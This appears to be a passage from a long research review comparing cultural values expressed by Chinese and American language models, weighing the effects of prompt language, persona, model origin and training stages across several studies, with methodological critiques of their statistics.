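The researchers also asked for marketing advice, which is closer to how people use chatbots. They asked whether an insurance company should use a slogan about "your future, your peace of mind" or one about "your family's future, your promise". MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that the family slogan was more likely to be recommended when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English.

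When the researchers added the persona "You are an average person born and living in China" to English questions, the answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like those to Chinese prompts. This suggests that the language may work as a hint about who is asking. Auditors therefore need to vary language and persona separately, as Haslett and colleagues did.

Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards need care here. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$, divides a difference between averages by the standard deviation:

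$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{zh}}-\bar{x}_{\text{en}}}{s}$$

In a study of people, $s$ reflects how much people differ from each other, but with 100 answers from one model, it reflects how much the answers vary between runs, which can be very little. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a $d$ of 0.92, a "large" effect, for a language difference of 0.21 points on a five-point scale, which few users would notice.

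### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang wrote their study as a direct reply to Lu and colleagues. They object that the earlier study tested only two models with 4 to 12 items per task, and that without published items and prompts, nobody can check whether the models had seen the questions in training. They wrote 30 to 60 new items per experiment on the same themes and tested four American and four Chinese models in English and Chinese.

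This table shows how much higher (or lower) each model's average rating was in Chinese than in English, in the three experiments that used rating scales. An asterisk marks differences with $p<0.05$.

| Model | Improvement over time (0 to 1) | Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | Future of relationships (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.025* | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Ernie 4.5 | +0.008 | −0.18* | +0.10 |
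| Kimi K2 | −0.008 | −0.03 | −0.30* |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.015* | +0.57* | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.005 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.010 | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.008 | −0.18* | +0.23* |
| Grok 4 | 0.000 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Average | +0.005 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Prompt language seems to change some models' answers on some tasks, in directions that cancel out. Sun and Wang conclude that its effect is negligible, and the averages are close to zero, but seven of the 24 differences are significant, when we would expect about one by chance. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found something similar in advice, where the local language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions.

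The paper doesn't report an equivalence test, which would check whether the average effect is too small to matter, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. In the first experiment, the average difference of 0.0053 with $p=0.15$ implies a 95% interval from about −0.002 to +0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real interval is somewhat wider because answers from the same model aren't independent, but a medium or large average effect on this task is still very unlikely.

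The task doesn't seem to measure what Lu and colleagues measured. Sun and Wang present this experiment as a replication of the collectivism scales, but in their sample item two people are in conflict and the model estimates how likely their relationship is to improve. Half the items add a sentence saying that people often grow and change, which raised scores by 0.165, about thirty times as much as the switch to Chinese. A model could give harmony high priority and still rate two particular people as unlikely to reconcile.

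This also weakens the experiment as evidence about origin. The paper's main table gives $p=0.15$ for origin and language together, but the supplement gives that value for language alone. The supplement also reports a significant difference by origin, with Chinese models scoring 0.021 higher ($p=0.009$). This gap is very small and measures optimism about other people's relationships, so it doesn't support a regional split in values either.

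The second experiment may have missed the effect it was designed to detect. Each scenario about someone's behaviour came with four statements, some attributing the behaviour to personality and others to circumstances. The $p$-values are consistent with a test that pooled all 120 ratings for each language. If Sun and Wang pooled the ratings without reversing the scores for one type of statement, a shift in attribution from personality to circumstances would have cancelled out.

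Their instructions may have had the same effect. The sample prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the scenario and not to assume unstated details such as cultural background. If asking in Chinese changes the answers by hinting that the user is Chinese, a model following this instruction would ignore the hint. The models also had to give reasons, which Lu and colleagues did not require. This might make the answers more careful, but it makes the two studies harder to compare.

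Sun and Wang ran every model at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word and can hide real shifts in its answers. Suppose that at a higher temperature a model would answer 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest when asked in English, but 4 in 55% and 5 in 45% when asked in Chinese. Its average rating would rise from 4.10 to 4.45, yet at temperature zero it would answer 4 in both languages. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues used the same setting, so it can't explain why the studies disagree. But if they are right about this, many of the original study's 100 answers per language may have been near copies, which would make the effect sizes even less meaningful.

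In one part of the follow-up, which stayed closer to the original, Sun and Wang reused the picture of overlapping circles and added three similar items. Only Ernie chose differently in the two languages, as it had in the first study, while GPT-4.1 made the same choices in both. Four items are too few for a firm conclusion.

*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the reply, saying it did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize" the original conclusions. That seems fair for GPT-4 and Ernie 3.5, because Sun and Wang tested later versions with different questions. But they are right that two models can't establish a general rule. Lu and colleagues probably found a real effect in the models they tested, but there is little reason to expect it in every current model. A more informative follow-up would give the original scales to many newer models, with randomness switched on and no instruction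 to ignore culture.

### When each model reacts differently to language

Hu and colleagues tested every combination of model origin and question language on eight tasks, with 100 answers per combination. They compared GPT-4o with Ernie 4.5 and, for the drawing tasks, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with Baidu's iRAG-1.0.

In one task, the models saw sets such as seagull, sky and dog and chose the two items that go together best. East Asian respondents tend to pair things that are related in a scene (seagull and sky), while Americans tend to pair members of a category (seagull and dog). Higher scores mean more pairings by relationship:

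| | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |

The language effect is (−1.48 + 1.60)/2 = 0.06, which is practically zero because language shifted the two models by about a point and a half each in opposite directions. GPT-4o moved as the human data would suggest, and Ernie moved the other way. The origin effect is −2.06, so the American model made more supposedly East Asian pairings.

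The other tasks were just as irregular. Across the 18 measures in the paper's summary, the difference between the American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on seven, contradicted it on nine and was absent on two. The difference between languages matched the human pattern on eight, contradicted it on seven and was absent on three. Both matched about as often as chance would predict. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models have a "machine culture" of their own, rather than the culture of their developers or of the language they are using.

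With only one company per country, some of this could reflect differences between OpenAI's and Baidu's products. The language effects in the drawing tasks could also come from the judge models that scored the pictures, because they received their instructions in the same language as the prompt.

Most of the tasks concern thinking style and emotion, so they say little about whether a model ranks autonomy above harmony. The closest one asks why an employee keeps turning up late and lets the model rate individual and collective causes. Hu and colleagues count Ernie's results as partly contradicting the human pattern, because it rated both kinds of cause higher than GPT-4o did. Taking the difference between the two ratings removes that general tendency to give high numbers:

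| | Collective causes | Individual causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 3.17 | 4.75 | −1.58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 4.67 | −1.86 |
| Asked in Chinese | 3.05 | 4.68 | −1.63 |
| Asked in English | 2.93 | 4.74 | −1.81 |

On this measure, origin and language both have small effects in the expected direction, and the effect of origin (0.28) is somewhat larger than that of language (0.18). Individual causes lead by a wide margin in every row.

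A task about ideal emotions shows a different problem. The models answered as if they were a person, rating how often they would like to have each of 39 feelings. Asked in English, Ernie gave calm, pleasant feelings the maximum score of 5 in all 100 runs. Scores already at the top of the scale leave no room for a cultural difference to appear. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots helpful and upbeat, which seems plausible.

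### Political writing

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of the two effects. Lim and Röttger took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and inserted them into realistic requests, such as writing a letter to one's boss about the issue. Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3) each answered 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model then labelled the stance of every text, from entirely favourable to entirely critical. The researchers chose this judge from six candidates by comparing their labels with human labels for 500 texts, and it was about equally accurate in both languages.

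Each effect was measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions of stances, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Changing the language of the question gave an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing the model's origin gave 0.0559. The language effect is about a fifth larger, a statistically significant difference ($p<0.05$).

The divergence has no direction, so it helps to look at the stances themselves. These percentages average the published figures for the two models in each group, combining texts that lean clearly one way with those that are entirely one-sided:

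| | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable on China issues, Chinese models | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Favourable on China issues, American models | 26.7% | 11.6% |
| Critical on US issues, Chinese models | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| Critical on US issues, American models | 12.2% | 14.2% |

On China, language matters far more. Asking in Chinese raises the favourable share by an average of 19.6 percentage points, while choosing a Chinese model raises it by 7.4. An American model asked in Chinese is more favourable than a Chinese model asked in English. On the United States, the order reverses, with 11.5 points for origin and 4.6 for language. That second figure is an average of two opposite changes, because Chinese models become much more critical in Chinese and American models slightly less so. (The American set includes some issues that are really about China, such as panda diplomacy,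 so a critical text isn't always critical of the United States.)

A home-language comparison would therefore be badly misleading here. It would show a 27-point gap in favourable texts about China, but nearly three quarters of that gap would come from the language of the question.

We can't assume the same proportions for autonomy and harmony. Published writing about Xi Jinping differs enormously between Chinese and English, and models learn from it. Chinese and English advice about ageing parents probably differs less. Lim and Röttger also treat their findings about origin as descriptive, since Chinese and American models differ in training data and much else besides the developer's country.

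### Moral judgements, and the language of the reasoning

Research on moral dilemmas shows that the effect of "prompt language" can combine the effects of the language of the question and the language in which the model writes out its reasoning, which may be different. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated these effects by testing all four combinations of English and Chinese in nine models.

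One study used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, plus 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The analysis suggested that it prioritized equality in English and loyalty in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict.

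Changing the language of the story shifted the models' verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. Li and colleagues averaged the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, so these numbers measure instability, not a consistent move towards loyalty. In a separate comparison, models were more lenient overall when they read and reasoned in Chinese than in English. In both collections, they already judged people less harshly than the human raters did.

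The larger effect may not be purely linguistic. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This partly assigns a persona, and in the study by Lu and colleagues, the English persona alone shifted answers. Li and colleagues ran a control experiment to address this concern, but an instruction that mentions only the output language would have been a cleaner test of the effect of language.

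Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. An auditor who asks such a model a question in Chinese could therefore be testing mostly English reasoning. This may be one reason why language effects vary so much between models. Audits of reasoning models should report the language of the reasoning.

The study also suggests that audits of relational values should separate respect for parents from loyalty to institutions, since a model that defers to employers may not defer to parents. The study's Reddit stories are mostly about families and its Chinese dilemmas are mostly about institutions, and a single score for "authority" behaved inconsistently across the two sets. Separating the two values improved the predictions.

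In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no clear sign that models emphasize harmony more when reasoning in Chinese. They tested 13 open models on moral questions in six languages, then had a judge model identify the ethical theories behind one Qwen model's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which looks for the best overall outcome, was the most common type in Chinese, English and every other language except Hindi. The evidence on Chinese is limited because it comes from a single model, and the expert who checked the judge's labels looked only at explanations in English and Hindi.

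The verdicts differed much more than the reasoning. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models' agreement with the human majority (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites similarly uneven results for trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

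Lower agreement in some languages may have little to do with values. A model that understands Hindi poorly will make more mistakes in Hindi, and some of these will look like different moral priorities. Even when a model understands both languages well, a change of verdict may not be cultural. Li and colleagues cite research finding that bilingual people's moral judgements can shift, often in a utilitarian direction, simply because they are using a foreign language. Translation may also slightly change what an item means.

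## Are Chinese models closer to Chinese people than American models are?

There is little sign that Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than American models are. In the largest comparison, by Haslett and colleagues, models from both countries answered much more like Americans than like Chinese people. The Chinese models leaned towards Americans slightly less than the American models did on one survey, and just as much on the other. However, neither survey includes a choice between autonomy and harmony, so the finding is mostly about other values.

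### A difference between models is not a resemblance to people

Studies of Chinese and Western models often mix up two questions. One is whether the two groups of models differ from each other. The other is whether each group resembles the people of its own country. Here is an invented example, with scores for individualism on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 30 |
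| Models | 80 | 65 |

On individualism, the Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than the American models are (35 points away against 50), but they are much closer to Americans (5 points away) than to Chinese people. An audit that tests only models would miss their closeness to Americans. It would find a regional split in the expected direction, because the Chinese models are 15 points less individualist than the American ones.

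In the free-text results of *LLM-GLOBE*, the Chinese models showed more loyalty to family and organisation than the American ones. This compares the models with each other and doesn't measure how close they were to Chinese people. It is therefore compatible with the results of Haslett and colleagues, even though the two studies seem to disagree.

### Twenty models and two surveys

Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models the MFQ-2 and the 19 WVS questions about which acts are justifiable. Each model answered each survey 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and persona. The human reference samples were 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American for the WVS.

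The researchers averaged each model's ratings over the 20 runs and correlated them with each respondent's ratings to measure similarity. The first analysis used no personas. It compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese and American respondents with the models' answers in English, so the results already included any benefit from using the respondents' own language.

On the WVS questions, the models were on average 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. This gap was about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, or roughly 0.285 compared with 0.315. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.175, and the models' origin made no detectable difference to it ($p>0.7$).

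The WVS analysis covered only 15 models because Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 each refused at least one question, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 runs. More models answered when they had a persona, and the later analyses with personas left out only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. The same items accounted for the models' closer match to Americans with and without personas, so the exclusions probably don't explain it. But only the MFQ-2 results fully support the claim that all twenty models resemble Americans more than Chinese people.

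### Small effects that add up

In a second analysis, Haslett and colleagues measured how much a model's similarity to a respondent rises when the language, the persona or the model's origin matches the respondent's country:

| What matches | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | +0.017 | +0.042 |
| Persona | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| Model origin | +0.004 | +0.008 |

Language and persona each matter about five times as much as a model's origin on the WVS questions, but all the effects are small compared with the American lead. A Chinese persona moved American models slightly more than Chinese ones on these questions, so Chinese models showed no special ability to answer as Chinese people.

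The researchers conclude that these factors only slightly reduce the lean towards Americans. That is true of each factor separately, but their combined effect is larger than the table suggests. Switching from English to Chinese moves the model closer to Chinese respondents and further from Americans, so the lead shrinks by about twice the figure in the table. Changing all three factors from American to Chinese reduces the WVS lead by roughly 0.19, including the interactions. If the average lead with personas is still about 0.30, it would be around 0.40 for an American model with an American persona, asked in English, and 0.20 for a Chinese model with a Chinese persona, asked in Chinese. The reduction is substantial, but even the most Chinese set-up available would still give answers closer to those of Americans.

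Language has a similarly weak effect on newer models. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models and compared the answers with those of respondents in 13 country-language combinations, including one for China. This table shows how much closer each model came to the local respondents, on average, than when it answered in English with no country mentioned. In that baseline, the gap between models and respondents was 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

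| Model | Local language only | Persona from the country | Predicting a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | +0.020 | +0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.059 | +0.075 |

Using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly worse, including the only Chinese one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), by contrast, reports that language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries. Asking a model to predict people's answers worked at least as well as giving it a persona in every case, and China was among the places where it helped most. This suggests that the models contain more information about how Chinese people answer than their default answers reflect. A low similarity to Chinese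 people therefore describes a model's default answers and doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks information about China.

### The American lead comes mostly from care and sexual morality

To find out which questions produced the American lead, Haslett and colleagues removed them from the analysis in turn. On the MFQ-2, they removed the six items for each moral concern together. These are the approximate leads that remain in the three cases most relevant here:

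| Items removed | American lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Care | 0.119 |
| Loyalty | 0.190 |
| Authority | 0.203 |

The care items account for about a third of the lead. Americans and the models gave them very high ratings, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ones. The Chinese and American models did not differ in how they rated these items.

Removing either loyalty or authority, the two concerns closest to relational values, increases the American lead, so these items bring the models relatively closer to Chinese people. The lead on the MFQ-2 is therefore poor evidence that the models share American individualism. Care for others is arguably a relational value too, although the questionnaire treats it as concern about harm to anyone rather than as a duty to one's family.

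On the WVS, the questions about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them contributed most to the lead. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and corporal punishment and claiming such benefits more justifiable. Without the question on homosexuality, the lead would shrink by about a tenth. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

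None of the 19 questions is about whether a person should put family harmony before their own plans. The closest is probably the one on divorce, which can set a person's own wishes against the family's, and it contributed very little. The study shows that Chinese models don't reproduce Chinese opinion on a range of moral issues, but it can't show whether they would give the woman with the distant job offer the same advice as most Chinese people would.

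### How agreement within a country affects similarity

The average Chinese ratings on the MFQ-2 were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's ratings. This can happen if Chinese people agree with each other less than Americans do.

Averaging the similarity between a model $x$ and the $N$ respondents from a country gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,i)=c\;r(x,\bar{p})$$

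Here $\bar{p}$ is the country's average profile, calculated from standardised ratings, and $r(x,\bar{p})$ is the model's correlation with it. The factor $c$ is the standard deviation of $\bar{p}$. It equals 1 if everyone in the country gives the same standardised ratings and falls towards 0 as people disagree more, because their differences cancel out in the average.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 for Americans and 0.3 for Chinese people, and a model correlates at 0.6 with both national averages. Its average similarity is then 0.30 with Americans and 0.18 with Chinese people. The model appears closer to Americans by 0.12, although it is equally close to both national averages.

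The odd MFQ-2 result implies that $c$ was lower for the Chinese respondents. The Chinese average correlates perfectly with itself, so its similarity to individual Chinese people is the Chinese $c$. Its similarity to individual Americans is the American $c$ multiplied by the correlation between the two countries' averages, which is at most 1. The similarity to Americans can be larger only if Americans agreed with each other more than the Chinese respondents did.

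Haslett and colleagues recognise that the result shows how much values vary within a society. In a follow-up analysis, they found that every model leaned towards Americans much more than the average Chinese ratings did. But the model in the example could also pass this test, so it doesn't solve the problem. If the two national averages correlate at 0.64, the Chinese average leans towards Americans by only 0.02, while the model leans by 0.12.

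Some of the MFQ-2 lead may therefore come from disagreement among Chinese respondents, but probably not all of it, since the ratings for care differ so clearly. The WVS result looks more reliable because the Chinese average in that survey was closer to individual Chinese people, as expected. Reporting each model's correlation with the two national averages would settle the question for both surveys.

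### DeepSeek and GPT on Hofstede's questionnaire

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, also found that Chinese models resemble Americans. They gave a 24-question survey by Hofstede to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models, collecting 20 sets of answers per condition. They then added up the differences between each model's scores and a country's published scores on six dimensions. A total of up to 90 counted as strong alignment with the country, and a total between 90 and 120 as soft alignment. Without a national persona, the distances were:

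| Model | English: to US | English: to China | Chinese: to US | Chinese: to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 299 | 120 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 | 245 | 145 | 196 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 223 | 99 | 213 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 216 | 137 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 183 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 192 | 128 | 185 | 228 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in both English and Chinese, and adding a Chinese persona didn't change that. GPT-4.1, an American model, was the only one that aligned strongly with China, and only when asked in Chinese. OpenAI's models were closer to China on average than DeepSeek's, with a mean distance of 202 compared with 272 in English, and 179 compared with 215 in Chinese.

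The distances are less reliable than they look. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose the constants so that the models' scores would be centred on 50. A model's distance to China therefore depends partly on which other models were in the study. The distances also match the old American individualism score of 91, not the current score of 60. With the current score, DeepSeek-V3's distance to the United States in English would rise from 69 to about 100, which is no longer a strong alignment. DeepSeek-V3 would still be much closer to the United States than to China, whatever China's new individualism score is.

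Differences between models don't depend on the constants, and for individualism they are quite informative. The score is

$$35(m_{\text{security}}-m_{\text{time}})+35(m_{\text{respect}}-m_{\text{interest}})+C$$

where each $m$ is an average rating from 1 (most important) to 5 (least important). A model scores high if it puts personal time above job security, and interesting work above a job that family and friends respect. This second comparison is close to the conflict between autonomy and relational values. In English, DeepSeek's models scored 96 and 104, higher than all four OpenAI models, which scored between 52 and 85. In Chinese, DeepSeek's average was still higher (83 against 68), but the two companies' scores overlapped.

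This is evidence against the expected regional split, but only for two companies and four questions about jobs. Luther and Brown also told every model to answer as "an average person" and reworded some questions to ask about such a person, so some answers may be guesses about people in general.

### Which people do the models resemble?

A comparison with only two countries can't show that a model's answers are specifically American, because the model might be even closer to Swedes or Canadians. The United States and China also differ in many ways, including wealth, and any of these differences could explain the result.

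*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a wider range of populations. The models leaned towards WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), but they also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. A population's wealth was a better predictor of the models' alignment with it than whether it was Western. Asking a model to answer as someone from a given population reduced the bias but didn't remove it. These findings don't contradict those of Haslett and colleagues, since a model can match Chinese people better than many poorer populations and still match Americans best.

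In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models resemble any national population. They tested 106 models on 242 WVS questions, each in 625 invented situations, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same values and sorted them by their values into five groups. Each country can then be described by the proportion of its people in each group. The largest group, at 37% of respondents, is curious and independent, and it is most common in both English-speaking countries and East Asia.

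Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and all six GPT models that the researchers list individually were closest to the same group of people, who score very high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This group contains about 10% of respondents and is concentrated in South America and Eastern Europe. A model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people may therefore not be very close to either.

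The study's value rankings don't show the expected split between American and Chinese models. Self-direction is among the top three values of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Doubao, but not of GPT-5 or the two Claude models. Conformity is in the top three for both Claude models, but for none of the eleven Chinese models listed.

These scores deserve some caution, however. The researchers used five language models to match survey questions to values, and all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence would have been a more natural choice, since Schwartz defines it as concern for the welfare of people one is close to. The researchers also didn't centre the scores. One of the five groups, the "quiet conformists", simply scores low on all ten values, and some of the distance between models and people may likewise come from how strongly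 the models agree with everything. Most of the prompts were also in English, so it remains unclear how the Chinese models would answer in Chinese.

### What a national average leaves out

An average for China combines students in big cities with elderly farmers. A model could be close to the students and far from the farmers, and its distance from the average would not show this.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured this kind of variation by comparing ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they calculated how far the model's most common answer was from the respondent's, then averaged over questions to get an alignment score between 0 and 1.

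Country mattered a great deal. The average score was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, a larger difference than the researchers found for any single social characteristic. Still, some of the other differences were substantial:

- Religion: Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims.
- Income: people who live comfortably on their household income scored about 0.04 higher than those who find it very difficult.
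- Education: scores rose with each level, with a noticeable jump from a master's degree to a doctorate.
- Age: the youngest and oldest people scored lowest on average, but the pattern varied between models.
- Place: people in the countryside scored highest, though there was no steady trend from city to village.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's alignment score. For most models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation, and fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, depending on the model, which left most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

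Country mattered less for the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, which come closer to measuring value priorities than questions about politics or gay rights do. For the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, country explained a much smaller share of the variation on these questions, and less than social characteristics did. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's 2011 argument that values vary much more within countries than between them. In the older psychology debate that Wightman and colleagues recount, Akaliyski and others take the other side and defend nations as meaningful cultural units.

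The survey has no Chinese respondents, so the pattern in China could be different. But if education has a similar effect there, a sample of students would make models look closer to Chinese people than they are. That is a problem for the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, which compared models only with students. Haslett and colleagues used much larger samples but didn't report similarity separately by age, education or region. Separate results would show whether Chinese models are closer than American ones to some part of the Chinese population, which the national comparison could easily miss.

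## What in a model's making could produce regional differences in values?

Every stage of training could in principle produce regional differences in values. In experiments, changing the training text has changed the opinions models express and how they represent concepts. But none of these experiments shows that training made Chinese models favour harmony or Western models favour autonomy. Some parts of training also push models from different countries towards the same answers.

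### Why finished models can't test the imprinting explanation

Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast they report to two stages of "cultural imprinting". A model takes on a culture from its pretraining text, and human feedback then adds to the imprint. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't test it, because the final gap between Chinese and Western models is a sum:

$$G_{\text{final}}=G_{\text{base}}+(\Delta_C-\Delta_W)$$

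Here $G_{\text{base}}$ is the gap between the *base models*, which have only been pretrained, and $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_W$ are the changes that post-training makes in the Chinese and Western groups. Suppose finished Chinese models score 0.6 points higher on harmony. The imprinting explanation fits if pretraining and post-training each contributed 0.3 points. But the final gap would also be 0.6 if pretraining produced all of it, or if Western models started 0.2 points ahead and post-training then shifted the gap by 0.8 points in the Chinese models' favor.

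Researchers can separate the two terms by testing the same models before and after post-training, since many developers of open models release both versions. But a base model only continues text, so its answers to survey questions can be close to random. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rozado's finding that chat models lean left politically while their base versions are fairly neutral. Post-training may have created that lean, but the base models would also look neutral if their answers were random, because random answers average out near the centre.

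Researchers can instead train models that differ only in their data. This gives much clearer evidence of cause and effect, but training is expensive, so the models are usually small.

### Local custom against personal preference

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) is the before-and-after study closest to autonomy and harmony. Its scenarios set a personal preference against a local custom. For example, a guest at a dinner in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

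| Model | Origin | Effect of post-training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | Large shift towards preference | Often allows the preference |
| OLMo 2 7B | US | Shift towards custom | Mixed |
| Qwen3 4B | China | Slight shift towards preference | Mostly follows custom |
| DeepSeek 7B | China | Shift towards custom | Mostly follows custom |
| Mistral 7B | France | Largest shift towards custom | Almost always follows custom |

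The French model follows custom more than either Chinese model, even when both people in the scenario would prefer not to. An audit of only the finished American and Chinese models would miss this and find roughly the expected split. It would also miss how the two Chinese models reached similar positions. Post-training moved Qwen towards personal preference, so its tendency to follow custom must come from pretraining. In DeepSeek, post-training strengthened that tendency.

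Borah and colleagues note that Meta describes using human feedback to make Llama helpful, which might lead the model to support stated preferences. They call this evidence correlational because such descriptions give little information about the training data. Following custom is also an imprecise measure of harmony, since it includes leaving a 15–20% tip in an American restaurant.

### The mix of languages in the training text

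*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* suggests that English-language advice, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. A model that learned to give advice mainly from English text would then be individualist too, and one trained on more Chinese text might be less so. The paper doesn't test this.

The best controlled evidence that a second language matters comes from *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026). The researchers trained 40 small models with the same architecture and training recipe, some on English alone and the others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese. They then looked at where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective, in each model's internal representations.

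Two models trained separately use different internal coordinates, so the researchers first aligned each pair using 3,000 other common words. After alignment, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models in where they placed the concepts by more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. This held even when both models were trained on the same amount of English from different documents. Chinese training text could therefore affect how a model handles a question asked in English.

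The experiment doesn't show that Chinese makes a model more collectivist. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language, and Mukherjee and colleagues measured internal representations instead of advice. Their models have 310 million parameters, far fewer than the models people use as chatbots.

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), a study of brain data, compares a larger pair of models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, and the Chinese model Baichuan2-7B, whose text was about 55% Chinese. The two have the same architecture and size, but their training data differ in quality and content as well as language. Giving both base models a set of family dilemmas would be an easy first test of the pretraining half of the imprinting explanation.

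Pretraining seems to supply the moral concepts that such a test would need. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models represent five moral concerns separately, and that post-training changes these representations differently across model families. However, a model can distinguish loyalty from care without ranking either higher.

Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for text matching its answers to moral questions. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. Post-training data make up far less than 2.8% of a model's training data, so they are overrepresented among the matches, and the split is not strong evidence that pretraining dominates. Most of the matches were in the explanations, with few in the final decisions.

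### Example answers and human ratings

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then moves on to training on preferences between answers. The human-feedback part of the imprinting explanation concerns this later step, but the example answers may matter more.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models through both steps. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

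Training on example answers quickly changed the models' stances. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and almost all of that increase came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca, another set, was 67% supportive and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model moved in the same directions, so base models from two countries picked up similar stances from the same examples.

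Training on two popular sets of preference data, one rated by people and the other by an AI model, then had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is a bit strong, since one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points, though most changes were much smaller. The effect was probably smaller because the two answers in a typical pair express nearly the same values and differ mainly in style, so learning to prefer one teaches the model little about values.

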